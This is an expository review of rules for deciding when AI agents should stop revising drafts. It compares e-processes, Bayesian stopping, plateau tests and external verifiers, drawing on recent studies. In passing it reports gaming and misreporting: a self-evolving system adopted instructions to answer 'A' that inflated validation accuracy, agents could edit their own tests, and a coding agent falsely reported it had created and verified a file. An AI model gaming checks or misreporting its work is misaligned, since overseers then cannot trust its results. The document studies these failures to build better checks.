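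All of this assumes that, on an unsolvable task, the next draft is no more likely to reach any given score than a draft picked at random from the pool, whatever has happened so far. If that holds, small p-values are no more common than they should be, and each bet is fair or unfavourable to the gambler.

### The test on MBPP+

Cho and Sun tested the rule on MBPP+, a set of short Python programming tasks, with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small, older model. The model wrote ten programs in sequence for each task. The agent saw how many of 30 tests each program passed, and a program counted as correct if it also passed 70 hidden tests. Of the 178 tasks set aside for the final comparison, the model wrote at least one correct program for 148 and none for the other 30. These 30 tasks stand in for unsolvable ones, although the model might have solved some of them with more attempts.

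The researchers compared the e-process with three other rules. The entropy rule stops when the model is at least as certain of its word choices as it typically is in correct programs. The stability rule stops when the score is at least 0.8 and has changed by no more than one test since the previous round. The single p-value rule stops as soon as one p-value is at or below α.

| Rule | False releases on 30 unsolved tasks | Releases on 148 solved tasks | Wrong share of those releases | Average round of release on solved tasks |
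|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 77% | 78% | 12% | 2.0 |
| Stability | 23% | 93% | 3% | 2.5 |
| Single p-value, α = 0.20 | 7% | 99% | 3% | 1.4 |
| Single p-value, α = 0.10 | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| E-process, α = 0.20 | 3% | 80% | 0% | 4.3 |
| E-process, α = 0.10 | 0% | 77% | 0% | 6.3 |
| E-process, α = 0.05 | 0% | 74% | 1% | 7.2 |

Among the rules that released anything, the e-process had the fewest false releases, but it was slow. Even a perfect score multiplies the evidence by only 1.56, because 24 of the 170 failures in the pool also had perfect scores. The evidence therefore takes at least six rounds to reach 10. On the solved tasks, 85% of the first drafts were already correct, so the agent usually used the extra rounds to confirm that it could do the task.

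The single p-value rule is harder for the e-process to beat than entropy or stability. Only a perfect score has a p-value below 0.20, so at that level the rule stops at the first program that passes all 30 visible tests. Over all 178 tasks, it returned 143 correct programs and 6 wrong ones, usually in the first or second round. The e-process at α = 0.10 returned 114 correct programs and no wrong ones. Losing 29 correct programs to avoid 6 wrong ones is worthwhile only if a wrong program does more harm than about five correct ones do good, before counting the e-process's extra rounds.

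With only 30 unsolved tasks, the false release rates are imprecise. The e-process had no false releases, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to 11.6% (95% interval), so it doesn't confirm that the rate is below the promised 10%. It also doesn't show that the e-process is better than stopping at the first perfect score, which had two false releases. The e-process's advantage is much clearer over the entropy rule, which had 23, and the stability rule, which had seven.

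The results also depend on the number of visible tests and on the betting function. With 20 tests instead of 30, the e-process at α = 0.10 released on 65% of solved tasks, and with 10 tests it never released. A more aggressive betting function raised the release rate from 77% to 82% and made the average release earlier, at round 4.4, but it also released falsely on one unsolved task.

### A wrong program that kept scoring well

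One of the 30 unsolved tasks, Mbpp/74, shows how the key assumption can fail. The program had to check whether a list of words follows a pattern, as "red, green, green" matches "a, b, b". The model's program was wrong in all ten rounds but passed 29 of the 30 visible tests each time, a score of 0.967. The entropy rule released the program in the first round and the stability rule in the second.

The e-process at α = 0.10 did not release it. Thirty-six of the failures in the pool had scored at least as well, so the p-value was 0.216 and each round multiplied the evidence by 1.185. After ten rounds the evidence stood at 5.47, short of the required 10. It was still growing, and at the same rate it would have crossed 10 in round 14, so the round limit prevented the error, though Cho and Sun present this as a case of safe abstention. At α = 0.20 the agent needs evidence of only 5, which this task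 reached in round ten, and that accounts for the one false release at that level.

If the assumption had held, the chance of scoring this well would have been at most 0.216 in each round and about 2 in 10 million for ten rounds in a row. It is far more likely that the model kept making the same mistake and the visible tests kept missing it. Once that had happened a few times, another score of 0.967 was almost certain. The e-process counted each repeat as new evidence, although the ten scores together provided little more evidence than the first one alone.

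A stricter pool wouldn't solve this. Correct programs can build up evidence only if a perfect score multiplies it by more than 1. A wrong program that gets a perfect score every round then builds up evidence just as fast, and the agent in this study would have released it in round six. More rounds help the agent only if a wrong program that gets a perfect score in one round can score lower in another.

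Cho and Sun do allow for small departures from the assumed distribution of p-values. If the probability of any event differs from its assumed value by at most ε in each round, the false release rate over T rounds is at most α(1 + Mε)^T, where M is the largest possible multiplier. With M = 1.56, ε = 0.05 and ten rounds, the limit rises from 10% to 21%. On Mbpp/74, the gap after a few rounds was probably closer to 0.8, which makes the limit useless.

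Evidence about the task can also come from drafts the agent doesn't return. On Mbpp/643, a task about finding the letter z inside a word, the model alternated between correct programs with perfect scores and wrong ones that scored 0.967. Both kinds added to the total evidence, which passed the required 10 in round nine, when the program happened to be correct. With a threshold of 8.5, the agent would have stopped in round eight and returned a wrong program.

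An e-process only protects against the error described by its null hypothesis. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) needs no pool of failures because its hypothesis is about a signal in the model's reasoning, such as how many times in a row the model has reached the same answer. The model stops and answers when the signal has stayed above its own recent trend for long enough. Ville's inequality limits how often the rule detects a rise that isn't there, but it doesn't limit how often the model stops on a wrong answer, because a model that keeps reaching the same wrong answer produces a real rise. Across three models and four mathematics benchmarks, the rule reached 69.0% accuracy with at most 80% of the tokens, compared with 72.6% for full reasoning.

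### Comparing whole runs

A developer can allow for recurring mistakes by comparing whole runs instead of separate scores. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, use this approach to stop a model reasoning about a question with missing information. At regular intervals, their program calculates the density of phrases such as "without the details" in the text so far. It records the highest density reached on each of a set of answerable questions, then sets the stopping threshold so that only a small share of these maxima exceed it.

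Each maximum covers every check of that run, so the threshold needs no further correction, even if the densities at successive points are closely related. The threshold controls how often the rule stops too early on an answerable question. Averaged over 12 models, the rule made this error on 2.6–5.5% of questions in four mathematics benchmarks, and it stopped on 49–75% of the unanswerable ones. A limit on reasoning length, calibrated in the same way, wrongly stopped on 0.6% to 21% of questions because the benchmarks differ in how much reasoning their questions need.

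An agent could apply the same idea to a revision loop by comparing the best score in its current run with the best scores in earlier runs that never produced a correct draft. Ten scores of 0.967 would then count as a single result. But if more than 5% of those failed runs had reached a perfect score, no score would be high enough to keep the false release rate at 5%, and the developer would need a better check.

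In *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026) also learn from complete runs, but they treat each new draft as its own hypothesis. In each round, the agent compares its recent scores with those of wrong drafts from the same round of earlier runs. This allows for a bias that grows with each revision, provided it grew the same way in the earlier runs. In a simulation of 50 rounds, the check's reward gradually shifted from the right target to a neighbouring wrong one. With the permitted error rate set at 10%, about 8% of the drafts the agent stopped on were wrong.

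Testing every draft separately brings back the problem of repeated looks, so the permitted error has to be split across the rounds. If 10% is split equally across 30 rounds, each draft needs an evidence value of 300 instead of 10. The measure that Hegazy and colleagues use can be at most one more than the number of earlier runs. Their protein-design experiment had 199 runs, which limits the value to 200, so no draft could reach 300. They therefore use another 100 runs to find how far they can lower the requirement while keeping the error rate within its limit.

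Every draft in these runs needs a correct label, and the runs must come from the same distribution as the new run. A new model, a different revision prompt or a harder set of tasks would break that condition. The method is better suited to a company that runs one loop thousands of times than to an agent facing an unfamiliar request.

### Does the stopping rule matter?

Many Bayesian statisticians think repeated looks require no correction. They hold that an agent should update its belief with every verdict, whatever its reasons for stopping. Suppose two agents use the check from Wald's test and each sees three straight passes. One had planned exactly three checks, and the other had planned to continue until the likelihood ratio reached 19. The ratio is 27 for both, so if half of all drafts are correct, each agent's draft has a 27/28 (96%) probability of being correct. As with shrinkage, the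 decision to stop adds no information to the verdicts already counted.

A frequentist statistician would still distinguish the two agents. If the first accepts only when all three checks pass, it accepts 2.7% of wrong drafts. If the second never gives up on a draft, it eventually accepts between 3.4% and 5.3% of wrong drafts. The frequentist measures the share of wrong drafts that get accepted, while the Bayesian measures the share of accepted drafts that are wrong.

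When the check's error rates are known and the draft doesn't change, the two approaches largely agree. If the draft is wrong, the likelihood ratio is an e-process, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 19 is at most 1/19. The 40% error rate at the start of this section comes from stopping at the first pass and ignoring the earlier fails. A Bayesian agent would count those fails, and with the check from Wald's test, nine fails followed by a pass would leave its probability that the draft is right close to zero.

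The Bayesian argument holds only if the agent has the correct prior and error rates, and accounts for every verdict and any dependence between verdicts. If only 10% of drafts are correct but the agent assumes 50%, three passes make it 96% confident when it should be 75% confident. Wrong error rates cause similar problems, as VRR-Stop's failure with the Llama judge showed. Wald's test keeps its specified error rates whatever the share of correct drafts, but when only 10% are correct, about 24% of the drafts it accepts are wrong.

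*Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (Huang, Ma and Zhou, 2026) shows how much the prior matters in a related problem. Many systems ask a model the same question several times and return the most common answer. The paper's method aims to stop as soon as it can identify that answer with a chosen level of confidence. If there are only two possible answers and the model gives one of them 70% of the time, Wald's test reaches 95% confidence when one answer is four ahead. With more possible answers, the method uses past questions to learn a prior for how the model's answers are distributed.

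In a simulation, the model gave its most common answer half of the time and seven others less often. With a target of 70% confidence, a rule given this distribution took about four samples and identified the most common answer 75% of the time. A rule with an uninformative prior stopped after one sample and was right only 50% of the time. Its prior treated every possible split between the two leading answers as equally likely, so a single answer raised its confidence to 75%, past the target. But with a target of 95%, the same rule took about 25 samples when 12 were enough.

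Even a correct posterior applies only to the question it was built to answer. On a set of common-sense questions, the rule with the uninformative prior identified the most common answer in at least 99.6% of cases for each of three models. That answer was correct only 86–90% of the time, and asking the same model again could not close the gap.

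## Stopping when improvement ends and returning an earlier draft

An agent can decide when to stop by watching how its scores change instead of how high they are. It stops when its drafts' scores no longer improve and returns the highest-scoring draft so far. This requires less accuracy from the grader, because a constant bias doesn't change which of two drafts scores higher.

The change between two self-scores has three parts:

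change in score = change in true quality + change in bias + difference in noise.

Subtracting the earlier draft's score from the later one's cancels any error the grader repeats on both, including a constant bias, but a bias that grows between drafts still looks like progress. Noise becomes a bigger problem because the difference contains the noise of both gradings. If each grading's noise has a standard deviation of 10, the difference has a standard deviation of 14.1, and a revision that adds 3 points will appear to lower the score about 42% of the time.

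### Eleven versions of advice for rice farmers

In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 write advice for rice farmers, using data on yields, soil and weather in 28 Japanese fields, and revise it ten times. In each round the model wrote code for new analyses, read the results and rewrote its advice. Twelve crop scientists and 14 language models then scored all eleven versions from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, such as clarity and practicality. They saw the versions in random order and didn't know which round each came from.

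The experts' average score rose from 3.68 for the first draft to 4.91 in round 3, then fell to 2.64 in round 10, so an agent that returned its last draft would have given the farmers worse advice than it started with. The first draft's advice on temperature contained no numbers, while the round 3 version specified a water depth of 3–5 cm in cool periods. Later versions became wordier and more abstract. They also discussed costs, although the data contained no economic information, and the experts' scores for cost consideration went up while most of their other scores went down.

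The language models scored every criterion higher than the experts did, by 1.4 to 2.3 points on average. Their overall score peaked at 6.21 in round 4 and was still 5.18 in round 10, so a threshold of 5 would have accepted a draft that the experts rated 2.64. But the models ranked the eleven versions in much the same order as the experts did, with rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.90. The models' average scores peaked within one round of the experts' on all seven criteria and on the overall average.

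Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that finding the peak only requires ranking the drafts correctly, and that a constant shift in the scores doesn't change the ranking. But the models overscored the first draft by 1.1 points and the last by 2.5, so they rated the last draft above the first when the experts rated it a full point below. The peak was still visible because true quality fell faster after it than the bias grew. The growing bias could have hidden a slower decline.

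Single judges were much less dependable than the panel. The best, Gemini 3.0 Pro, placed the peak within one round of where the experts did in seven of the eight series (the seven criteria and their average). The worst, Claude Sonnet 4, did so in only one (12.5%), while picking a round at random would succeed at least 27% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 had also written the advice. Because the study used only one writer, it can't show whether the model failed because it was judging its own work or because it was a poor judge of this kind of work.

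The researchers recommend testing several judges against one set of expert scores and excluding any from the writer's model family. The agent would then stop when the best score so far no longer rises, and an expert would check only the chosen draft. The researchers present this as practical guidance from a single case and didn't test it in a live loop. Their judges scored all eleven versions, whereas an agent can tell that a draft was the best only after writing at least one worse draft.

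A middle draft also did best in *CC-GSEO-Bench* (2025), where an agent revised texts to increase their influence on the answers of AI search engines. A selecting agent chose among ten iterations and most often picked the fifth.

### Ranking drafts instead of grading them

The rice judges graded each version, and the grades determined the ranking. An agent can instead show a judge two drafts and ask which is better. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared the two methods on 7,000 pairs of answers, with GPT-5 as the judge.

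| Method | Pairs that tied | Share of the possible gain over random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Grade each answer from 0 to 100 | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Compare the two answers directly | 3.9% | 61.2% |

GPT-5 used only about 20 different grades, so many answers of unequal quality got the same grade. When two answers tied but one had a higher reference score, comparing them directly nearly always produced a choice, which was right 78.5% of the time. A run of equal grades in a revision loop may therefore mean that the grading is coarse, not that the work has stopped improving.

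A stronger model can be a worse grader. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two models judged descriptions of a simulated lander's flights. The stronger model ranked them more accurately than the weaker one but graded them less accurately, because it gave so many of them a 0 or a 9 that half of the pairs it had to separate had equal grades.

Direct comparison lost its advantage when Landesberg had judges choose the best of four answers and counted the tokens they used. Comparing every pair among four answers takes six comparisons, while grading them takes four calls. This difference matters less for an agent that compares each new draft only with the best one so far. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), comparison agreed better with human scores because it placed papers more accurately on the scale, not because it ordered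 them better, and recalibrating the scores removed its advantage.

The same paper points to evidence that language models can have circular preferences, choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. An agent that always keeps the winner of each comparison could therefore keep replacing drafts without making progress. Requiring a new draft to win by a clear margin, as VRR-Guard does with its votes, makes this less likely.

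### A test for the end of improvement

A single weak revision doesn't show that progress is over, even when the judge is accurate. Yin, Liu and Qi (2026), in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, combine evidence from several rounds. Their systems revise a prompt or a set of written instructions that a model will use on many questions. In each round, the system proposes a new version, tests it and the current one on the same validation questions, which have known answers, and adopts the new version only if it gets more of them right.

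The accuracy of the current version is a poor guide to when to stop. It stays flat whenever the system rejects a proposal, whether the proposal was nearly good enough or much worse. The stopping rule therefore uses the paired results. For each question, X is 1 if the new version corrects a wrong answer, −1 if it spoils a right one, and 0 if nothing changes. The developer sets a minimum worthwhile gain, ε, which was one percentage point in the main experiments. Each question then multiplies the evidence that expected gains have fallen below this minimum by

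1 + λ(ε − X),

where λ, the size of the bet, is between 0 and 0.5. With λ = 0.4, a spoiled answer multiplies the evidence by 1.404, an unchanged one by 1.004 and a corrected one by 0.604. For 200 validation questions, this gives:

| Answers corrected | Answers spoiled | Evidence multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 6 | 6.0 |

The product works like an e-process, except that it builds up evidence for stopping. A single product would react slowly after early success. If the first round corrected 12 answers and spoiled 2, the product would need ten unchanged rounds to reach 20, the stopping threshold. The method therefore starts a new product at 1 in every round and stops when any of them reaches 20. A new product reaches 20 after four unchanged rounds.

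The round in which the largest product starts also indicates when improvement probably ended. A product that starts too early includes rounds that were still helping, and one that starts too late misses some of the evidence. If the largest product starts in round 2, the method treats round 1 as the last worthwhile gain and returns the version from that round. It skips any version the system adopted later, since that version may have won by only a question or two.

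The guarantee is weaker than that of an e-process. If every proposal still has an expected gain of at least ε, the rule runs for at least 20 rounds on average before a false alarm. Most of the experiments allowed 40 rounds, so the guarantee doesn't rule out a false alarm in most runs. A new product starts each round, and each has at most a 5% chance of ever causing a false alarm. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 20% by round 4 and 50% by round 10, but the bound reaches 100% by round 20.

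### What the test saved

Yin and colleagues ran their rule with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the version the rule returned with the one selected by the full run. The accuracy figures are for questions that the system hadn't used during revision.

| Benchmark | Stopped at | Version returned | Tokens saved | Accuracy at the start | Returned version | Full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
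| SearchQA | Round 4 of 40 | Round 1 | 91.6% | 77.21% | 82.43% | 82.00% |
| GSM8K | Round 4 of 40 | Round 1 | 89.8% | 84.00% | 97.40% | 98.20% |
| OfficeQA | Round 8 of 16 | Round 4 | 48.4% | 14.53% | 32.56% | 33.72% |

None of the accuracy differences between the last two columns is statistically significant, but OfficeQA had only 172 test questions, and its result is compatible with a loss of almost nine points. On GSM8K, the returned version also scored lower with two other models, by 1.6 and 1.2 points. Each of these gaps could be due to chance, but together they suggest that stopping early lost about a point of accuracy on GSM8K. That loss may be acceptable in exchange for using 84–93% fewer tokens.

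The researchers compared their rule only with the full run. A fixed limit of four rounds would have saved just as much on SearchQA and GSM8K with this model, but it wouldn't have adapted to slower progress. With Qwen3-32B, the rule ran until round 8 on GSM8K and round 12 on SearchQA.

SpreadsheetBench served as a control because the system kept improving on it. Validation accuracy rose from 0.375 to 0.70 over 16 rounds, with gains as late as round 11, and the rule never raised an alarm.

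On LiveMath, a set of mathematics questions, stopping early avoided a bad revision. The rule ended the run in round 8 and returned the version from round 1. In the full run, the system adopted instructions in round 16 that told the model to answer "A" without reasoning. Validation accuracy jumped because "A" was the right answer unusually often. The rule avoided this version only because progress had ended long before. If the system had adopted these instructions in round 2, they would have counted as a large improvement under the rule.

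All of this depends on validation questions with known answers, which an agent writing a single research brief doesn't have. The number of questions also matters, because a fresh product with λ = 0.4 would need four unchanged rounds to reach 20 with 200 questions, but 32 rounds with 24. OfficeQA had only 24 questions, so the alarm in round 8 must have come from proposals that spoiled more answers than they corrected.

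### Watching the text or asking the model

An agent without validation questions can still detect when its drafts stop changing. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) converts each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the distance between consecutive drafts. The loop ends when that distance stays below 0.06 for two rounds in a row. Computing the distance requires no calls to a language model.

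Shrivastava tested the rule on 60 questions from HotpotQA, which require a model to combine facts from several passages. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote, criticized and graded the answers. The rule used 38% fewer tokens than always running six rounds, with nearly the same quality (−0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1). Shrivastava also tried having the model grade every draft and stopping when the grade didn't rise. This ended the loop sooner but used 129% more tokens than the six rounds, with no gain in quality.

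Simpler limits did even better. Always stopping after three rounds saved 53% of the tokens at the same quality. Returning the first draft saved 86% and had the highest average score of any practical rule. It scored 0.700, against 0.670 for six rounds, though that lead could be due to chance. These questions have short answers, so there was little for revision to improve.

Shrivastava also calculated that picking the highest-scoring draft for each question would have raised the average score by 0.115, and concluded that finding the best round is the real open problem. Part of that gain probably comes from the optimizer's curse, because Shrivastava used the same noisy grades to pick the best draft and to measure its quality. With six equally good drafts, noise with a standard deviation of 0.09 would be enough to produce the whole gain.

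Another option is to ask the model whether to stop. In *TUMIX* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 15 agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. All 15 run on the same model but use different tools and methods. After at least two rounds, the model decides whether to end the loop, and a majority vote picks the final answer. The model is asked whether the answers show a clear consensus, not whether another round would help, and the prompt discourages stopping before round 3.

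With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this rule scored 32.3% on Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 very hard questions), compared with 32.4% for a fixed five rounds. On GPQA (graduate-level science questions), it scored 87.9%, compared with 86.7% for the fixed five rounds. It used about 49% as many model calls as the fixed five rounds. When the researchers let the model stop after a single round, accuracy fell because the model was overconfident and stopped too soon. A rule that requires no judgment, stopping when the majority answer stays the same for two rounds, was about as accurate (32.4% and 87.7%) but took more rounds.

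### When a plateau is misleading

Revision sometimes brings little improvement at first and much more later. In *GameAnything* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues had coding agents add new content to existing video games and revise it after a separate critic had played the result. One round of revision raised the score of Qwen3.8-Flash by only 0.8 points out of 100, which is within chance variation, but three rounds raised it by 14.8. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 1.1 points after one round and 7.6 after three. An agent that stopped because the first round barely raised its score would have missed most of these gains. The experiment probably exaggerates the delay, because on most tasks the first round was 20 minutes shorter than the later ones and, unlike them, did not use lessons from earlier tasks.

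How many revisions without improvement an agent should tolerate depends on how likely a jump in quality is and how large it would be. Suppose half of all tasks allow one jump of 10 points, which each revision has a 20% chance of finding, and the other half allow no improvement. The first revision has an expected gain of 1 point. Each failure makes it more likely that the task allows no improvement, so the expected gain drops to 0.78 after two failures, 0.58 after four and 0.49 after five. If each revision takes effort worth 0.5 points, the agent should stop after five failures. If the effort is worth 0.75 points, it should stop after three. One-step look-ahead, which considers only the next revision, is optimal here because the expected gain falls with each failure and there is nothing left to find after the jump.

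Stopping when improvement ends isn't optimal if flat rounds lead to a later jump in quality. The test by Yin and colleagues has the same weakness, because it checks whether the next revision is likely to help and assumes that once gains become too small, they stay small. A signal to stop before a late jump would be correct by that definition, but the agent would still lose the improvement.

A plateau can also mean that the agent is stuck on an error. In *TUMIX*, the agents' average accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 21.1% to 32.4% over six rounds, while the share of questions that at least one agent got right fell from 51.9% to 33.9%. By the end the two figures were almost equal, so on nearly every question the agents were either all right or all wrong. They had settled on wrong answers to about two thirds of the questions. On at least 18% of all questions, at least one agent had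 the right answer at the start but none had it at the end. A rule that stops revision once answers are stable would accept these errors as readily as correct answers. Returning an earlier draft would help only if the agent could tell which draft was right.

An agent that reaches a plateau can also change direction instead of stopping. *RSIGame* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds video games and compares each new version with the best one so far. When several comparisons in a row show no improvement, the system either returns the best version or starts again from it with new guidance from a person or a stronger model. Stopping at the plateau gave games of similar quality in fewer rounds, and keeping the best version prevented later revisions from undoing earlier gains.

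Starting with a stronger model may be cheaper than waiting for a weaker one's score to jump. In *GameAnything*, Qwen3.8-Flash scored 50.0 after three rounds for $1.90 per task, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 51.4 on its first attempt for $0.26.

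## Letting an outside check decide

When an agent has settled on a wrong answer, its own grades give it no reason to keep revising. The fifth position is therefore that the final verdict should come from a check the agent doesn't control.

### Gains that depended on the answer key

In 2023, two methods called RCI and Reflexion appeared to show that language models could greatly improve their answers by criticizing and revising them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) pointed out that, in both methods, the experimenters had compared each draft with the correct answer and ended the loop if it was right.

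Huang and colleagues ran the revision loop with the answer key and then without it, so that the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. They tested models on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and on HotpotQA, whose questions the models had to answer from memory.

| Model and benchmark | First draft | Up to two revisions, stopping by the key | Two revisions, no key |
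|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

This is a finding about stopping because the key never helped the model write a better answer. It only ended the loop before the model could revise a correct one, so accuracy could not fall. Random guessing would have done about as well. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a program that replaced each wrong answer with random untried options until the key confirmed one would fix half of the wrong answers in two tries. It would reach 87.9% starting from GPT-3.5's first drafts. Starting from GPT-4's, it would reach 91%, which is better than GPT-4 did.

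Without the answer key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell to 38.1% after one revision, so the model must have abandoned at least about half of its correct answers. The wrong options often looked relevant, and the prompt told the model to find problems with its answer. With more neutral prompts, GPT-4-Turbo lost between 0.5 and 3.5 points on GSM8K, or one to seven questions out of 200. Losses that small are only weak evidence that revision hurts accuracy, and they don't suggest that it helps.

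Later models often improve their answers by revising them, even without an answer key. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise each answer once and always accepted the revision. Accuracy rose in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set, most of all on logic problems whose solutions are easy to check. But when Zhang (2026) tested the same policy on 29 open-weight models in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, it lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task.

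Newer models would still benefit from an outside check. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected a wrong answer on 10.6% of the questions but changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 9.3%, so its accuracy rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%. A perfect check that kept it from changing correct first answers would have raised accuracy to 44.7%, although some of the corrections were probably lucky guesses. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey, also lists reliable external feedback as one of the conditions under which self-correction works.

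### When to pay for a strong check

In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that has a quick but fallible score, such as a model's confidence in the draft, and a reliable check that takes more time or money, such as a person's review. They prove that the best policy has two thresholds. The agent accepts a draft if its score is above the upper threshold, rejects it if the score is below the lower one, and uses the reliable check if the score falls in between.

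The thresholds follow from comparing three expected losses. Let w be the cheap score, and suppose that a share w of the drafts with that score are correct. Accepting a wrong draft loses A, rejecting a correct one loses R, and the strong check costs s and is always right. The expected losses are then

accept: A(1 − w)  reject: Rw  strong check: s.

Accepting is better than checking when w is above 1 − s/A, and rejecting is better than checking when w is below s/R. With A = 20, R = 4 and s = 1, the agent should reject when w is below 0.25, accept when w is above 0.95, and run the check in between.

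| Cheap score | Loss if it accepts | Loss if it rejects | Loss if it checks | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 18 | 0.4 | 1 | Reject |
| 0.50 | 10 | 2 | 1 | Check |
| 0.90 | 2 | 3.6 | 1 | Check |
| 0.98 | 0.4 | 3.9 | 1 | Accept |

The middle band disappears if the strong check costs more than AR/(A + R), which is 3.33 here. The agent should then never use the check, and a single threshold of A/(A + R), or 0.83, separates rejection from acceptance.

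In a revision loop, R has to include both the price of an unnecessary revision and the risk that the next revision damages the draft and the agent never writes another correct one. A round with a small model may cost only a cent. If R were that low, an agent following the formula would reject almost every draft rather than pay a person to check it, and an agent that keeps rejecting its drafts never delivers anything.

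The derivation assumes calibration, meaning that 90% of drafts with a score of 0.9 are correct. Yu and colleagues' model was at least 90% confident in 100 answers, and 23 of them were wrong. If A were 10 and s were 1, an agent that relied on those scores would accept every answer and lose an average of 2.3 per answer, compared with 1 if it checked them all.

The scores have to be sharp as well as calibrated. Sharp scores are often close to 0 or 1. Suppose half of all drafts are correct. A judge that gives every draft 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but with the losses in the table the agent would have to run the strong check on every draft. A judge whose scores were always 0.3 or 0.7 would be more informative, but the agent would still have to check every draft, because both scores fall in the middle band. If the scores were always 0.02 or 0.98, the agent would never need the strong check, and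 its average loss would fall from 1 to 0.24.

Few developers know whether a judge is calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues also give a method that adjusts the thresholds during use. Whenever the strong check finds a wrong draft, the method raises the acceptance threshold if the draft scored above it and lowers it by a smaller amount if the draft scored below. The sizes of the two steps make the threshold settle where only a chosen share of wrong drafts score above it. The rejection threshold works the same way for correct drafts. The agent must send a few randomly chosen drafts with very high or very low scores to the strong check, because otherwise it would never discover that it was accepting bad work. The error rates are averages over all drafts, so the rates on some kinds of task may be much higher.

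In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini attempted small Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time, and another model scored each move. Using those scores alone, it solved 33.6% of the puzzles. With a strong check of every move against the solution, it solved 44.2% and needed 5.32 checks per puzzle. With the two-threshold method, it solved 43.1% and needed 2.87 strong checks, 46% fewer. On the hardest level of the MATH competition problems, the two-threshold method reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, while checking everything reached 63.5% with 2.8.

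The saving was smaller on hard problems because the weaker check's scores for correct and wrong answers overlapped much more. On easy problems, its scores were usually close to 0 or 1. An agent therefore saves least on the work where it most needs help. The strong check in both experiments also had access to the correct answer, as in the 2023 studies. The results show how an agent can use a nearly perfect check less often, but most users don't have one.

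### A certificate that a program can verify

When an agent gathers facts with tools, a program can check whether its answer follows from what the tools returned. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) calls this evidence-carrying termination. To finish, the agent has to submit a certificate, not just announce that it is done. The certificate lists each required answer, the tool results behind it, and the calculation that connects them.

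Suppose a user asks how much a shop's sales rose between March and April. The certificate states the rise, cites the two tool results with the monthly figures, and names subtraction as the calculation. A fixed program then checks that both results exist, that the tool calls succeeded, and that the figures are for the right shop and months. It repeats the subtraction and compares its answer with the one in the certificate. If any check fails, the agent receives the reason and has to continue.

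Liu first made eight faulty versions of each of 36 finished tasks, each with a different kind of fault, such as a figure for the wrong date or a missing answer. The program accepted all 36 sound versions and none of the 288 faulty ones. The core of an existing completion critic accepted 252 faulty versions, seven of the eight for every task. This comparison favours the program, because Liu chose faults that matched the requirements it enforces. A language model that read the full record accepted 56 faulty versions and rejected half of the sound ones.

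A second experiment let the agents continue working. Half of the runs started with all the necessary evidence and half without it. In each run, the agent could make up to four decisions and three more tool calls.

| What ends the run | Stopped without the evidence (of 66) | Kept going when finished (of 66) | Supported completions (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing critic with its full controller | 40 | 0 | 92 |
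| Language model reading the full record | 18 | 21 | 64 |
| Certificate checked by a program | 0 | 0 | 97 |

The certificate prevented all 40 unsupported stops but led to only five more supported completions. Both methods finished all the runs that started with the evidence, so the totals imply that about 35 of the 66 incomplete runs ended with no accepted answer. That is an improvement if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. The certificate also added 0.9 decisions, about 4,650 tokens and a quarter of a cent per run.

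A valid certificate shows only that the answer follows from the recorded evidence, so if the sales database contains an error, the program will approve the wrong figure. Someone other than the agent also has to specify the required answers and permitted calculations in advance. This was straightforward in the six kinds of artificial data task that Liu tested.

### A check the agent cannot edit

A test suite stored next to the agent's work is only partly an outside check, since the agent may be able to change the tests. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a system that prevents this. Each loop has an agent that does the work, a gate that checks it, and a fixed budget. The gate reads the finished files but never the agent's account of them. The agent is not allowed to alter the gate's code or reference data, and the system looks for tampering after every turn. The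 loop ends successfully only when the gate passes the work, even if the agent claims to have finished earlier.

One accident showed the advantage of this arrangement. A commercial coding agent saved its work in the wrong folder and reported that it had created and verified the file. The gate rejected all four attempts because the right folder contained nothing new. A loop that relied on the agent's report would have ended after the first attempt, with no new file in the right folder.

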